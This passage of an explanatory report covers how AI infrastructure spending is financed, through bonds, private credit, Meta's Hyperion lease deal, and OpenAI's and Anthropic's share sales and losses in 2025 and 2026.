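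The same four companies planned capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. Their operating cash flow would have to grow by about a quarter just to cover it, with nothing left for dividends or share buybacks. Oracle's capital expenditure already exceeded its operating cash flow by about $13 billion in the 12 months to November 2025.

### Bonds and private credit

Companies with strong credit filled the gap by selling bonds. Oracle sold $18 billion in bonds in September 2025, and Meta sold $30 billion in October. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cites industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, and that about half the money would come from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

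Some of the debt comes from private credit, loans made by investment funds rather than banks or public bond markets. *Financing the AI boom* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026) found that such loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion. The funds charged these companies about the same interest margins as other borrowers. The bank suggested that either lenders were underestimating the risk or stock investors were overestimating AI's future earnings.

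Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how such a deal divides the risk. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the $27 billion project and Meta owns 20%. Meta rents the buildings on a lease with an initial term of four years and can leave when that term ends. But it guaranteed part of the property's value for the first 16 years, so it may have to compensate the investors if it leaves and the buildings are worth less than the guaranteed amount. Meta therefore keeps much of the risk that demand for AI will fall short, even though the investors supply most of the money at the start.

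None of the three spending rules includes a contract like this. Such contracts are also a reason to be careful with capital expenditure figures, since a company that rents a data centre may report much less investment than one that builds its own.

### Selling shares

AI developers without a profitable older business depend much more on outside investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its adjusted costs were therefore about $21 billion, and revenue covered slightly less than half of them.

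Investors covered the rest. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing services and chips to AI developers, so some of their money can return to them as sales. Such deals let a customer buy more than its revenue would allow, but if the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and the future orders.

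OpenAI's finances resemble Davidson's model more than Cotra's, since investors are paying for results they expect but haven't seen. Unlike the actors in Davidson's model after wake-up, these investors receive a share of the company and can decline to invest in the next round.

Anthropic raised money from the public in an initial public offering on November 19, which consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion (Associated Press, November 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). The offering amounted to about 5% of the company, which was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the first day's closing price. Shares pay no interest and never have to be repaid, which suits a company whose profits may be years away, but their buyers expect the company to be worth more later.

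Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If it kept growing at that rate and all the proceeds went to the company, an offering of $81 billion, the largest on record, would cover slightly less than one year. After that, customers would have to pay a much larger share of the bill, or investors would have to supply several times as much again.
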